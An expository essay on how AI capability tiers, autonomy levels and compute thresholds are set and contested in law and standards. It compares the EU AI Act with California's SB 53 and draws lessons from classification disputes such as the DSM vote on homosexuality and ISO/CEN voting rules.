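# Capability tiers and autonomy levels for AI as regulatory instruments: how they are set, gamed and revised

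## What tiers, levels and thresholds are, and why laws use them

Capability tiers and autonomy levels are ranked classes of AI systems. Legislators, standards bodies and AI companies use them to decide which systems need more care, and attach duties such as testing, reporting or human supervision to the higher classes. A class may depend on what a system can do, how much it does on its own, or an easily measured proxy for either. Authorities set the boundaries differently, so a model can fall into a demanding class in one jurisdiction and none in another.

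Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. Because the total is above 10^25, European Union law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and so belongs to the class "with systemic risk". This presumption is still in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's website (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). In California the same model is too small to be a "frontier model", because Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies that term only above 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

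Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer has no obligations arising from this model.

### The terms

A tier is a class in a ranked scheme, and a rule attaches duties to it. In a capability tier, membership depends on what a model can do, or on a stand-in for it. An autonomy level describes how a system and a person divide a task, and it need not carry any duty. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (software that takes actions with tools such as a web browser) by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These five levels are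 mainly a vocabulary for designers, but they become tiers when a rule attaches duties to them. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the same five levels and applies stricter controls to the higher ones.

A threshold is the value or finding at which a system or firm passes from one tier to the next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested in 2024, defines it more narrowly, as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. That definition fits the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law. It fits less well where the trigger is a judgement, such as a test team's conclusion that a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. AI companies' own policies contain many triggers of that sort.

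A proxy is a measurable quantity that rule-makers use in place of the thing they care about. The most common one in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the tier is the class of systemic-risk models, the concern is high-impact capability, the proxy is training compute, and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also decide to place a model in the tier if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, a power that would make little sense if compute itself were the concern.

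The word "frontier" sometimes names a fixed class of models and sometimes a position relative to other models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term for a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under either relative definition a model leaves the frontier as it ages, while under SB 53 it stays a frontier model until the law is amended. Schemes also differ in what their levels rank. The four "AI Assurance Levels" proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* rank audits, not AI systems, by how much confidence the auditor's findings deserve.

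### Capability, autonomy and harm

Schemes for AI mostly rank one of three properties: what a system can do, how much it does unsupervised, or how much harm its use could cause. A system can easily score high on one and low on another, but people tend to conflate the three because the systems that worry them most score high on all of them.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can set it separately from capability. Their example keeps the agent's capability constant by using the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and opens the web pages, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked.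 At the middle level, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and asks the user for comments. At the highest level, the user can only watch.

A weak system can equally have high autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day in the background of an application with nobody checking its results. Feng and colleagues use this example to separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take, but it also shows the difference between autonomy and capability.

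Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from real use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. They rose smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone drove the increase. The data cover one product and mostly one profession, and the length of a work stretch is only a rough proxy for autonomy, but the same software was plainly running at quite different levels of autonomy depending on who was using it.

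The range of tasks a system can do also complicates the word "capable". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade a Waymo self-driving car at 4 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, and ChatGPT-3.5 at 2. But they rank the chatbot higher for generality, because it can translate, advise and write code, while the car handles only driving tasks.

Harm is a separate matter because it depends on where a system acts and what it can access or change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, perhaps for millions of dollars. Both could use the same underlying model. Anthropic had its own model score 998,481 agent actions for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving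 patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. These scores are weak evidence, because a model was judging a model's behaviour and the company could not tell which actions were simulations, but the gaps are large enough that considerable error would not erase them.

The three properties are still related. Feng and colleagues grant that capability may influence autonomy, and few people would leave an incompetent agent alone with anything important. Most evaluations of autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks. A regulator who relied on these scores would overrate the autonomy of a highly capable agent that asks permission at every step and underrate that of a mediocre agent that nobody watches.

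The distinction also bears on whom a rule should address. Much of a model's capability is built into the model, so a law can regulate it through the developer. Autonomy and harm depend heavily on the tools and permissions a model is later given and the setting it is used in, which another company often decides. The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). California's definition of "catastrophic risk" combines all three properties. It sets a minimum level of harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) and lists ways of causing it, among them expert-level help with weapons (a capability) and cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight (a matter of autonomy). But whether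 the statute applies to a model depends on the model's training compute.

The main schemes are based on autonomy, training compute or dangerous capabilities. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks cars from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the driving they do. Researchers have proposed similar autonomy levels for AI agents, including a five-level scheme from Feng and colleagues. The EU, California and New York set thresholds for training compute, and the two states add a test of company revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own safety policies and test their models against those thresholds.

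### Why legislators draw steps

A tier determines who a law covers and what they must do. These can depend on different quantities. In California, training compute makes a company a "frontier developer", which must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer", which must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The EU uses training compute for both purposes, with different thresholds. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP.

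Duties could instead rise gradually. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls a law smooth when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, and bumpy when a small change sometimes alters the output dramatically and sometimes not at all. He favours smooth laws because a legislator who misplaces a point on a smooth scale makes everyone's treatment slightly wrong, whereas one who misplaces a step may cause people on the wrong side of it to be treated very differently from what they deserve. Most of his examples come from criminal law, where prison terms can vary in small increments. Many duties in AI law can't be divided this way. A company either publishes a safety framework or it doesn't, and half an incident report is of little use. Smoothness is easier to achieve when the output is money, and a fine that scales with turnover is already partly smooth.

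Lawyers have long defended precise rules because they give people notice of what the law requires. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) argues that a person can learn what a rule requires by looking it up, whereas a standard such as "take reasonable care" obliges him to study past cases and predict what a court will do. Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) also considers the government's costs. Rules typically cost more to write than standards, but less for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. The drawback is that a precise rule fits some cases badly. A compute threshold, for example, will catch some harmless large models and miss some harmful small ones.

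This argument supports precision more than it supports steps, since a legislator could also publish a smooth formula in advance. Steps are useful because they reduce the work of judging cases individually. Fennell (2021), in *Sizing Up Categories*, describes categories as shortcuts that people adopt when assessing each item separately would take too much effort. A regulator with a small staff can examine a dozen developers closely, but not several hundred. Fennell acknowledges that any sharp cutoff through a continuum is arbitrary and that small measurement errors can have large consequences. But she thinks a blurred boundary also causes trouble, because people near it can dispute which side they fall on.

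Laws also use thresholds to limit the burden of compliance. Bommasani and colleagues start from the principle of proportionality, that obligations should match the risk and fall on organisations with the resources to comply. Such thresholds are common outside AI. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below the enterprise threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and so are not subject to its record-keeping duties, while banks with $250 billion or more in assets receive extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

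Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect tools. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides them at a single point. Thresholds also draw attention to what can be counted, even when the underlying risk can't be. By default, they advise choosing a quantity that matches the rule's purpose, such as headcount or revenue to shelter small firms, test results to identify dangerous capabilities, or number of users to identify wide social impact.

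Practical concerns, however, favor measures further from the harm, such as training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but test results exist only once the model does, and its impact becomes visible only after release. The measures closest to the harm therefore tend to come too late for any duty that concerns how the developer trains the model. Some are also hard to measure in an agreed way, or hard for an outsider to check. Bommasani and colleagues point to New York, where an earlier AI rule let firms decide whether it covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. As a compromise, they suggest using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter and never alone. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered, how complex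 the determination is, and whether others can verify it.

### What a tier distributes

A threshold that looks technical can decide who pays for compliance. While SB 53 was before the California legislature, amendments moved developers with less than $500 million in revenue to a less stringent transparency report, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. A model's danger does not change when its developer's revenue passes that figure. The revenue test exists to allocate cost, which is easier to defend than using it to measure risk.

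Tiers also affect markets. In the EU, a provider that fails to meet the duties of its class can lose access to customers, and a classification can affect sales even without a penalty. Fennell points out that outsiders often treat each member of a category as an average member. A cautious developer may therefore be harmed by being grouped with riskier ones in a "high-risk" class, while a careless one may profit from a reassuring label.

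Autonomy levels help allocate blame after a crash. In a Level 2 car, the driver must stay engaged throughout. In a Level 3 car, the system drives under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. Because the level bears on who should have been watching the road, a manufacturer has reason to care about it well before any crash.

Zywicki (2026), writing about American banking, argues that once regulators set a threshold, affected firms and interest groups have strong incentives to lobby to move it, preserve it or exploit it. He adds that many banking thresholds have no link to inflation and no periodic review, so their reach grows without anyone deciding that it should. The reach of a fixed compute threshold can also grow as developers train larger models. It can shrink too, because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations and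 stay below the threshold.

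## How classifications are negotiated

Firms lobby over a threshold once it exists, but people also bargain over the classes while drawing them up. Sociologists have studied this bargaining in medicine, nursing and natural history. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) treat a classification system as a set of boxes that people use for jobs such as counting deaths or paying hospitals. They ask who makes the boxes, who may change them, and what happens to things that don't fit.

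### Three ideals that working schemes miss

Bowker and Star say an ideal classification has three properties. It sorts by a consistent principle, such as date or descent. Its classes are exclusive, so each item belongs in exactly one. It is also complete, covering everything in its domain. They had found no working system that met all three conditions, and doubted that any could.

The reasons are mostly practical. A librarian who follows the Library of Congress catalogue may still put bestsellers on a rental shelf and lock up the rare books, so the collection is sorted by two principles instead of one. Doctors disagree about which disease a patient has, especially if the disease carries a stigma. A landowner may not want anyone to record a new species on a valuable building site.

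The book's main example is the International Classification of Diseases, the list that health authorities use to code illness and causes of death. The list mixes at least four sorting principles, and making it complete would be impractical. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and full instructions for using them would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors instead rely on favourite causes, which vary by region and often disagree with autopsies. Where the family sees the certificate, doctors can record syphilis as heart failure or a suicide as a stroke.

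Every such list needs residual ("other") categories for whatever it does not name. The disease list has "not elsewhere classified" entries throughout, but never as a top-level class, so that uncertain cases do not collect under one disease or in one place. The position of the residual class matters even more in a law, because its duties (or lack of them) apply to everything the drafters failed to foresee.

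Bowker and Star also argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they want designers to treat it as an ethical choice. Their harshest example is apartheid South Africa, where the state sorted people into four racial groups that determined where they could live and work. More than 100,000 people formally appealed against their classification, and most lost.

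### The nurses' list

In a gentler case, nurses wanted their own work classified. Hospitals had long included nursing in the price of the room, and one nurse protested to Bowker and Star, "I am not a bed!" Researchers at the University of Iowa listed 336 nursing interventions, from giving pain relief through the spine to helping a patient cough, and sorted them into six domains and 26 classes. They tested the list in surveys and focus groups, and nurses in the field tried out categories and proposed new ones.

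The designers wanted a label to mean the same in every hospital, researchers and accountants to see work that medical records had left out, and nurses to keep control over how they did the work. These aims conflict. A detailed list makes more of the work visible, but it also helps managers to monitor it, split it up and hand the simpler parts to someone else. Keeping the list loose protects nurses' judgement but makes hospitals harder to compare.

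One intervention on the list, humour, shows the difficulty. A joke can help a frightened patient, but it is hard to say whether sarcasm counts, when the intervention ends or what an insurer should pay for it. According to *Classifying Nursing Work*, the designers compromised by standardising the interventions and leaving open the detailed activities under each one. A regulator who prescribes tests for AI models faces a similar choice. A fixed test lets outsiders compare models, but gives testers less room to investigate something odd in one of them.

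### Cooperating without agreeing

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies people with much less in common than the nurses, who all belonged to one profession. Annie Alexander, a sugar heiress and amateur naturalist, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about how the environment shapes evolution. The amateur collectors who supplied him liked camping and wanted to conserve California's wildlife, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted to serve the state.

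The collectors and biologists cooperated using what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough to suit each group's needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise. California itself was one. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. The museum's standard forms were another, since an amateur could record where and when he caught an animal without having a view on evolution. Star and Griesemer also list repositories, such as a museum's collection, and "ideal types", such as the concept of a species, which describes no individual specimen exactly. They conclude that groups can cooperate without consensus.

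A ranked class can also serve as a boundary object. Engineers use the levels of driving automation to describe a design, and lawyers use them to argue about blame. But the concept is easy to overapply, and not every vague term qualifies. Star later objected that much of the work citing it had concentrated on flexible meaning and neglected the rest of the model, including how people move between a loose shared version of an object and their own more exact one. Legal duties also make it harder to keep several meanings in use, because a court deciding whether a product belongs in a class must settle on one.

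Some schemes place different kinds of harm on a single scale. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, call the comparison of different entities by a common metric "commensuration" and analyse it as a form of power. California's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to this. The legislature let a risk qualify through either a number of casualties or a sum of damage, and so made a judgement about how lives compare with money, although it put no price on a life. Anthropic's ratings of agent actions commensurate fully, since they put a leaked medical record and a crashed server on the same risk scale. Whoever designs such a scale decides how much each kind of harm counts. Espeland and Stevens also examine what is at stake when people call something incommensurable. A legislature can refuse the comparison by banning a practice outright.

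### A diagnosis goes to the vote

The American Psychiatric Association's decision to stop classing homosexuality as a mental disorder is an unusually well-documented example of how classifications are negotiated. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) recounts that the association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in 1952 and a "sexual deviation" in 1968. Psychoanalysts such as Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides, whose evidence came largely from patients, attributed homosexuality to damage in childhood and offered cures. Researchers who studied people outside the clinic got different results. Alfred Kinsey's surveys found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists believed. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men and found no more disturbance among the gay men.

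Most psychiatrists ignored this research until activists forced them to address it. Bayer's *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1987) describes how protesters disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971 and won a place on the programme. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, masked to protect his career, told the audience that more than 200 of his gay colleagues were attending the convention. The next year almost 1,000 people came to hear the two sides debate. Bieber and Socarides defended the diagnosis. Judd Marmor, a vice-president of the association, replied that psychiatrists should heal people in distress and leave policing morals to others.

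Robert Spitzer, a member of the committee responsible for the manual, wrote the proposal that broke the deadlock. It relied on a new definition, reproduced in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), under which a psychiatric disorder must regularly cause distress or a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people had neither. Spitzer argued that if falling short of some ideal were enough to count as a disorder, the manual would also have to list celibacy, racism and vegetarianism. He also insisted that removing homosexuality from the manual would not mean that psychiatrists considered it normal.

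He proposed replacing it with "sexual orientation disturbance", a class for gay people who were unhappy with their orientation or wished to change it. Under this compromise, activists got the deletion, psychoanalysts could keep their theories and patients, and the association could hope for fewer protests at its conventions. Ronald Gold of the National Gay Task Force still objected to the new class. He argued that it ignored heterosexuals who were unhappy with their orientation, and that it would encourage psychiatrists to try to change gay people who had absorbed society's prejudice.

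Accounts differ on what happened next. In Drescher's version, the committee agreed with Spitzer, and other bodies then reviewed its work. Bayer reports that the committee never formally approved the proposal, that its chairman, Henry Brill, called it "completely divided", and that no member claimed to be an expert on homosexuality. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, agree that Spitzer went around the committee. Brill suggested surveying the membership, but the chairman of the research council that took up the proposal called this ridiculous: "You don't devise a nomenclature through a vote." The council then approved the change unanimously, mainly because it customarily accepted its task forces' findings.

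When the trustees first voted, on 15 December 1973, nine were in favour and four against, with two abstentions. They then softened the text to say that homosexuality by itself did not "necessarily" constitute a disorder, and approved it by thirteen to none, again with two abstentions. The definition in the manual's seventh printing omits "necessarily", the word that had won over the doubters.

Opponents collected more than 200 signatures and used a by-law intended for non-scientific policy to force a referendum. Bieber said he opposed deciding science by vote, but the trustees had already done so. The association's leaders sent members a letter asking them to uphold the decision. The letter did not mention that Spitzer and Gold had drafted it or that the National Gay Task Force had paid for the mailing. In April 1974 the association announced 5,854 votes for the trustees' position, 3,810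 against and 367 abstentions (Schmeck, 1974, *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals*).

That is a 58% majority of those who returned ballots. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, put the number of eligible voters at 17,910, so about 56% voted and roughly a third of the membership voted for the change. Opponents later claimed a turnout of only 25%. That figure is almost certainly wrong, since Gurel, Lorei and colleagues (1977), in *Patterns of association voting behavior*, found that 58% of eligible members voted in that year's balloting as a whole. A committee of inquiry cleared the letter's signers of unethical conduct, though it thought the secrecy unwise. It also objected to settling scientific questions by a vote of either members or trustees.

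After the vote, opinions changed more slowly than the manual. About four years later, a medical journal sent questionnaires to 10,000 members and counted the first 2,500 replies. Time's *Sick Again?* reports that 69% of these respondents called homosexuality usually a "pathological adaptation". People with strong views may have answered sooner, so the true share could have been lower. Even some of Spitzer's allies thought this way. Louis Jolyon West argued for the proposal on the research council but believed that homosexuality usually reflected a disturbance in maturing. Spitzer's definition let such people support the deletion while still disagreeing about homosexuality, much as Grinnell's collectors could fill in his forms without accepting his theories.

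The compromise left the manual inconsistent. The parent class, "sexual deviations", still covered people whose interests were directed "primarily toward objects other than people of the opposite sex". The association acknowledged in a footnote that this wording no longer fitted the change, but left it in place for the time being. It later replaced "sexual orientation disturbance" with "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Critics found the new class just as odd and asked whether short people unhappy about their height were also mentally ill. The association dropped this class too in 1987, fourteen years after the original deletion.

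### Does negotiated mean arbitrary?

Angry psychiatrists compared the trustees to a church council ruling on dogma. Behind the insult is a more general argument, which could apply to almost any class discussed so far:

1. People settled the boundary by bargaining, pressure or a vote.
2. Different people could have settled it elsewhere, even though the facts were the same.
3. If a boundary could have gone elsewhere on the same facts, the facts do not favour it over the alternatives.
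4. Therefore the boundary is arbitrary.

The first two premises are often true. A working group that astronomers set up to define "planet" split its 21 votes evenly among keeping Pluto as a planet, removing it and creating subclasses. Zachar and Kendler quote one astronomer's remark that people often say the choice of members decides a committee's outcome.

The third premise is the weak one because it confuses how people reached a decision with what supports it. A committee can reach a sound answer for poor reasons, and another committee with the same evidence can miss it. Hooker's results, for example, would have been just as good if the trustees had voted the other way.

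Bayer reports that Spitzer produced his definition of disorder only after deciding that homosexuality didn't belong in the manual. This looks like rationalisation, but the definition could still be tested against other conditions, and it did rather badly. Opponents pointed out that it would also exclude conditions they considered plainly pathological, and Spitzer himself recognised its inadequacy within a year. The deletion of homosexuality survived anyway, because the case for it had never depended on that one definition.

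A realist would reject the argument more directly, by saying that some boundaries between classes follow real differences in the world. Zachar and Kendler think that Pluto should never have been classed as a planet, or homosexuality as a disorder. If those classifications were mistakes, there must be some fact they got wrong. The definition astronomers adopted in 2006 requires a planet to orbit a sun, be massive enough to become round, and not share its orbital region with a larger group of objects. Pluto fails the last condition, and would have failed it however the astronomers had voted.

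The usual reply is that the world has more natural divisions than any one classification can use. Roundness is also a real property, and defining planets by it could have raised their number above 20. Geophysicists preferred to classify a body by its own properties, while specialists in orbits cared about its role in the larger system. The facts ruled out some options, such as counting Pluto as a planet but not Eris, a similar body discovered in 2005. The choice between roundness and orbit, however, depended on what astronomers wanted the category for.

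A classification's purpose matters more in psychiatry than in astronomy, because a psychiatric label affects the people it is applied to, while Pluto is the same object whatever astronomers call it. Being gay, for example, is a different experience in a society that treats it as an illness. Spitzer's later article, *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, traces the dispute to a value judgement about heterosexuality.

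The reply is persuasive, but it implies that the realist is right on an important point, which is that a negotiated class can be wrong. Given a purpose, evidence can show that a line is in a bad place. Usually, only the line's exact position within the range that the evidence supports is arbitrary. A legislator who wants to catch the most capable AI models has good reason to set a compute threshold far above the level of a student project. But 10^25 operations is attractive mainly because it is a round number, and nothing in particular happens to a model at that level that would not happen at 2 × 10^25.

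Zachar and Kendler advise scientists to leave such disagreements open when they can. When they can't, they recommend that a group of recognised experts consult widely and decide by a process that the wider community considers fair. Regulators can seldom wait, because nobody can enforce a duty until its boundary is set. A fair procedure cannot justify a boundary that defeats its own purpose, but it gives those who preferred another defensible boundary a reason to accept the one chosen. This is partly why standards committees have elaborate voting rules.

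### Risk classes for AI

*The AI risk repository* (2024) combined the categories from 74 existing frameworks for classifying AI risk into a common database of 1,725 distinct risks. It found that the frameworks vary considerably in how well they meet accepted criteria for a good classification. The variety alone doesn't show that the frameworks are arbitrary, because a company's security team and a legislature may need different categories. But it makes it hard to believe that AI risks fall naturally into one set of categories.

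*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the Act's classes for AI systems into unacceptable, high and minimal risk, and traces them to an abstract assessment by the EU legislator and the Commission. It finds no specific method for calculating risk in the texts it examines, from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. A company that disputes its class therefore has no official calculation to check. Because the paper analyses legal texts, it cannot show who bargained for what.

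On that reading, minimal risk is the Act's residual category. It covers any system that fits neither of the other classes, and the Act only encourages providers of such systems to follow voluntary codes. The disease list has its residual entries scattered throughout to keep the damage local, whereas the EU's drafters made theirs a top-level class. A dangerous use that the drafters overlooked therefore starts in the class with the lightest duties and stays there until someone amends the Act's list.

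The Act's criteria are also abstract enough to leave part of the assessment to the companies that build or use the systems. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) notes that legal analysts had found the classification rules complex, but that nobody had studied how practitioners without legal training apply them. The study turned the rules into a web-based tool and analysed how practitioners used it to classify systems. Doctors faced with too many codes for a death certificate fell back on the ones they knew. A company classifying its own product may be just as confused, and it also saves money if it settles on the lower class.

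## How standards committees settle disputes

Standards committees expect disagreements and have written rules for settling them, whereas the psychiatrists had to improvise when their committee split over a diagnosis. Those rules matter for AI because the EU's AI Act defines which systems are high-risk but leaves much of the detail of providers' duties to standards. The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A committee can therefore raise or lower the cost of compliance for high-risk systems without changing which systems count as high-risk.

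### From proposal to published standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write worldwide standards. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. In all four, only national bodies can vote, so a company gains influence by getting its employees appointed as experts and by persuading its national body.

Under the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a proposal for a new standard needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's active member countries (P-members) that vote. At least four or five P-members must also promise to provide experts, who form a working group and write a draft. The experts speak for themselves, not for the country that appointed them. The committee then circulates the draft for comment for at least eight weeks. It must respond to every comment but need not accept any. It keeps revising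 the draft until the chair finds a consensus or the committee defers or abandons the project.

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition blocks consensus only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee must have tried to reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes, a stricter test that none of these bodies requires.

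The definition leaves the committee's leaders to decide case by case whose interests are "concerned" and whether the objectors are an important part of those interests. Objectors have a right to be heard, and the leaders must try in good faith to satisfy them. If the leaders can't resolve sustained opposition, they may record it and carry on. When they doubt whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting can settle the matter.

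The national bodies then vote on the draft, usually twice, first at an "enquiry", which also collects comments, and then on the final text. The European procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) has the same two ballots but different thresholds.

| | ISO and IEC | CEN | CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
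| Needed to pass | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 55% of votes in favour, from countries with 65% of the voting members' population | A majority of votes, and 71% of votes weighted by country |
| Afterwards | National bodies may adopt the standard | National bodies must adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards | As in CEN |

In ISO the limit on negative votes usually matters more than the two-thirds rule. If 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because 30% of the votes are negative and the limit is a quarter. If six other countries also vote in favour, the negative share falls to exactly a quarter and the draft passes. ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes that come without technical comments.

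Technical changes are almost impossible once the final vote begins. Secretariats file any new comments for the next revision, so a country that wants different wording has to win it before the vote. The stakes are higher in Europe, where an outvoted national body must normally still adopt the standard as its own.

CEN and CENELEC count votes twice on work the Commission has requested, once for all members and once for a core group called "Blue-type" members. If only the core group approves, the standard passes. If only the full membership approves, the matter goes to the Technical Board, where the core group decides unless the board reaches a consensus. CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced this procedure to implement an EU rule about the national bodies of European Economic Area countries.

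A national body that thinks ISO or IEC has broken its rules, or acted against trade, safety, health or the environment, has eight weeks to appeal. The appeal can go from the subcommittee to the technical committee, then the technical management board and finally the council board. Appeals about drafts must raise a question of principle or a threat to ISO's or IEC's reputation, and work on the draft continues during the appeal. But at CEN and CENELEC, a pending appeal can delay confirmation of a standard that has passed its vote. At a later stage, EU law lets a member state or the European Parliament formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission may then restrict it or withdraw its legal effect.

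### Ways out of a deadlock

Under both sets of rules, a committee that can't agree on a full standard may publish a Technical Specification, which needs less agreement and can coexist with a rival specification. But committees often get a full standard approved by rewriting the text to leave out the disputed point.

Standards committees can settle a dispute by narrowing a standard's scope. When ISO was writing ISO 26000, its 2010 guide to social responsibility, many participants feared that it would become another certificate for buyers to demand. The published guide states that it is not meant for certification.

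A committee can also leave a term undefined. ISO and IEC ask owners of patents needed for a standard to license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Their directives don't define a reasonable price and leave the negotiation to the parties. Patent owners and manufacturers can both support that wording because each expects to win the argument about price later.

Committees can also allow several options. In the early 1980s the engineering association IEEE could not agree on one design for local computer networks, so it standardised three: Ethernet, token bus and token ring. Buyers eventually settled the matter by choosing Ethernet.

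A committee can also turn a requirement into a note. An early draft of HTML5, the language of web pages, said browser makers should support the Ogg Theora video format. Apple and Nokia objected. In December 2007 the editor replaced the sentence with a remark that a common format would be helpful but that none yet suited everyone. The final standard names no video format.

Finally, one side can take its work to another standards body. An IEEE group on short-range ultra-wideband radio spent years split between two designs and disbanded in January 2006. By then, the backers of one design had taken it to Ecma International, which published it as a standard.

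All five methods produce a document, but someone still has to answer the original question, and with AI tiers that would often be the company classifying its own product. If a committee leaves "significant risk" undefined, the company will interpret it, and if it permits three tests, the company can pick the easiest. Options do less harm in networking standards, where a bad choice mostly hurts the buyer, than in safety rules, where it may hurt someone else.

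### What theory predicts

Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) models two firms that prefer different standards but would both rather agree than be incompatible. In a market, each firm can commit to its own design and hope that the other follows. This is quick, but both may commit at once and end up incompatible. In a committee, each firm holds out until one gives way. Agreement takes longer but is more likely, and in the model the greater chance of agreement outweighs the delay. A mixture of the two does better still, since a firm can negotiate while keeping the option of moving first.

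For AI, this model predicts that official tiers will arrive late, after leading developers have published their own, and suggests that the developers' versions will strongly influence the official ones. But the model assumes that everyone prefers any agreement to none. That may be false when a standard imposes duties, because a company that wants to avoid them loses little by holding out.

Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) tests whether commercial stakes slow committees down. It covers the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, from 1993 to 2003, a period when the internet became a business and the task force slowed down. Simcoe measured the private sector's share of each working group's email discussion. He then compared documents meant to become standards with informational and experimental ones, which go through a similar process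 but endorse nothing. More commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the would-be standards but not for the other documents. This helps rule out the explanation that commercial topics were simply harder, since harder topics should have slowed both kinds of document.

If the same holds for AI, committees should agree fairly quickly on autonomy levels that serve only as vocabulary, and more slowly once a law attaches costs to them. But the evidence comes from one unusually open organisation, and its disputes were about compatibility, where firms at least share an interest in their products working together.

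Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) explains which body a firm will approach for certification. Firms want a friendly certifier, but users learn less from its approval. A firm with an attractive product can use a lenient body, while one with a weaker product needs a tougher body and must offer users more concessions. Lerner and Tirole's later study with Chiao examined the rules of real standards organisations and found that those friendlier to technology sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. Applied to AI, the model predicts that well-known developers will favour bodies they can influence, and that customers will learn little from those bodies' certificates.

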